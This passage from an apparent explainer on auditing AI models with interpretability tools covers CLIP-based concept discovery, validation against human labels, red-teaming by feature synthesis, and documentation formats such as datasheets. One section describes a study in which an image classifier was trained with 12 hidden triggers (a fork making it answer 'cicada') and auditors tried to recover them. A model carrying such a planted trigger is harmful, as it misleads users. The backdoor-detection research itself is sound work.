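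The method found, for example, that about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtle pictures show a beach and 15% an underwater scene. On NICO++, a dataset with deliberately misleading backgrounds, 73% to 74% of the pictures it retrieved had the right background, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method. However, the new method's cut-off is relative, so it will flag something in almost any class, even a fairly balanced one.

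The circularity arises because CLIP both supplies the vectors and determines which concepts are essential. If CLIP associates two things wrongly, both steps may repeat the error. The developers acknowledge that what CLIP has learned limits the concepts they can find. One of their validation tests has the same weakness, because it compares the latents' activations with CLIP's similarity scores. The correlation was 0.71, but it could be high even if the activations and the scores were both wrong.

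The tests against human labels are better evidence. On six labelled datasets, the latents had an average F1 score of 0.72, where 1 means no missed concepts and no false alarms. The score was 0.83 for objects but only 0.55 for facial emotions, so findings about facial emotions need more checking.

Independent data can help tell a fault in the tool's data from a fact about the model when the two datasets' errors have different sources. A second CLIP model trained on the same captions is therefore a poor check. BAGEL has a similar problem on datasets without human labels, because it uses CLIP's labels both to calculate concept frequencies and to train its probes. Human labels help if the labelers haven't seen the model's answers, and experiments such as changing the names on applications don't use the tool's data.

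Girrbach and colleagues used human labels to check their software. Two people labelled 648 pictures, and neither ever chose "male" where the software chose "female", or the reverse. For perceived race and ethnicity, people agreed with the software about as often as with each other (0.64 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The human labels were thus too uncertain to be treated as the correct answers.

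### Generate inputs that no dataset contains

Running a tool on different datasets cannot reveal how the model responds to something that appears in none of them. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is a basic limit of interpretability tools that analyse a given dataset. The alternative is to construct inputs that produce a particular response from the model.

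One study trained an image classifier to respond to 12 hidden triggers. For example, a fork in a picture made it classify the picture as a cicada. Nine methods then produced images meant to reveal the triggers, and 1,000 people tried to pick each trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single method helped people succeed more than half the time. None worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole picture. Real faults may be harder to find, because implanted triggers tend to be unusually strong and an auditor doesn't get a list of options.

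Generated inputs can also depend on data. Some of the methods used an image generator, which has its own training data, and one selected natural image patches from a dataset. A person or a model still has to name what the images show, and people did this better than CLIP.

A simpler approach is to generate pictures from a prompt and use the prompt as their label. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this favours explanations that are too narrow. A neuron that responds to all pets would be active on generated pictures of dogs, so the explanation "dog" would pass the check. The auditor would have to generate pictures of cats as well to notice the mistake.

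### What should a tool's documentation say?

Two existing formats cover much of what an auditor needs. Datasheets for datasets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, record why and how people collected a dataset, what it contains, how they cleaned it and any known errors. Explainability fact sheets, which Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach proposed in 2020, describe an explanation method's function, operation, usability, safety and validation. An interpretability tool needs both, with a datasheet for every dataset it uses, including those behind its helper models. In the hiring example, a note that women account for 90% of the career breaks in the biographies would have warned the auditor before the first test.

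Recent releases are better at naming their data than at describing its faults. Korznikov and colleagues report training on 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, but their limitations section discusses the experiments, not the text. The ConceptScope paper names CLIP and ImageNet and discusses CLIP's limits, but its stated limitations do not mention ImageNet's wrong labels, which can put pictures in the wrong class when the method is used to look for biases.

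Girrbach and colleagues document much more. They report recovering 90.7% of LAION-400M's pairs in September 2022 and discarding regions less than 30 pixels wide or high. They also report that a person checked 200 pictures and found the boxes around people fully correct in 82.5% of them. They discuss the risks of labelling people by appearance, and release the gender and race labels only on request.

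Google has not published the pretraining data that Gemma Scope 2's training text was modelled on. A developer in this position could still publish counts from the text, such as how often refusals occur or how often "nurse" appears near "she" and "he".
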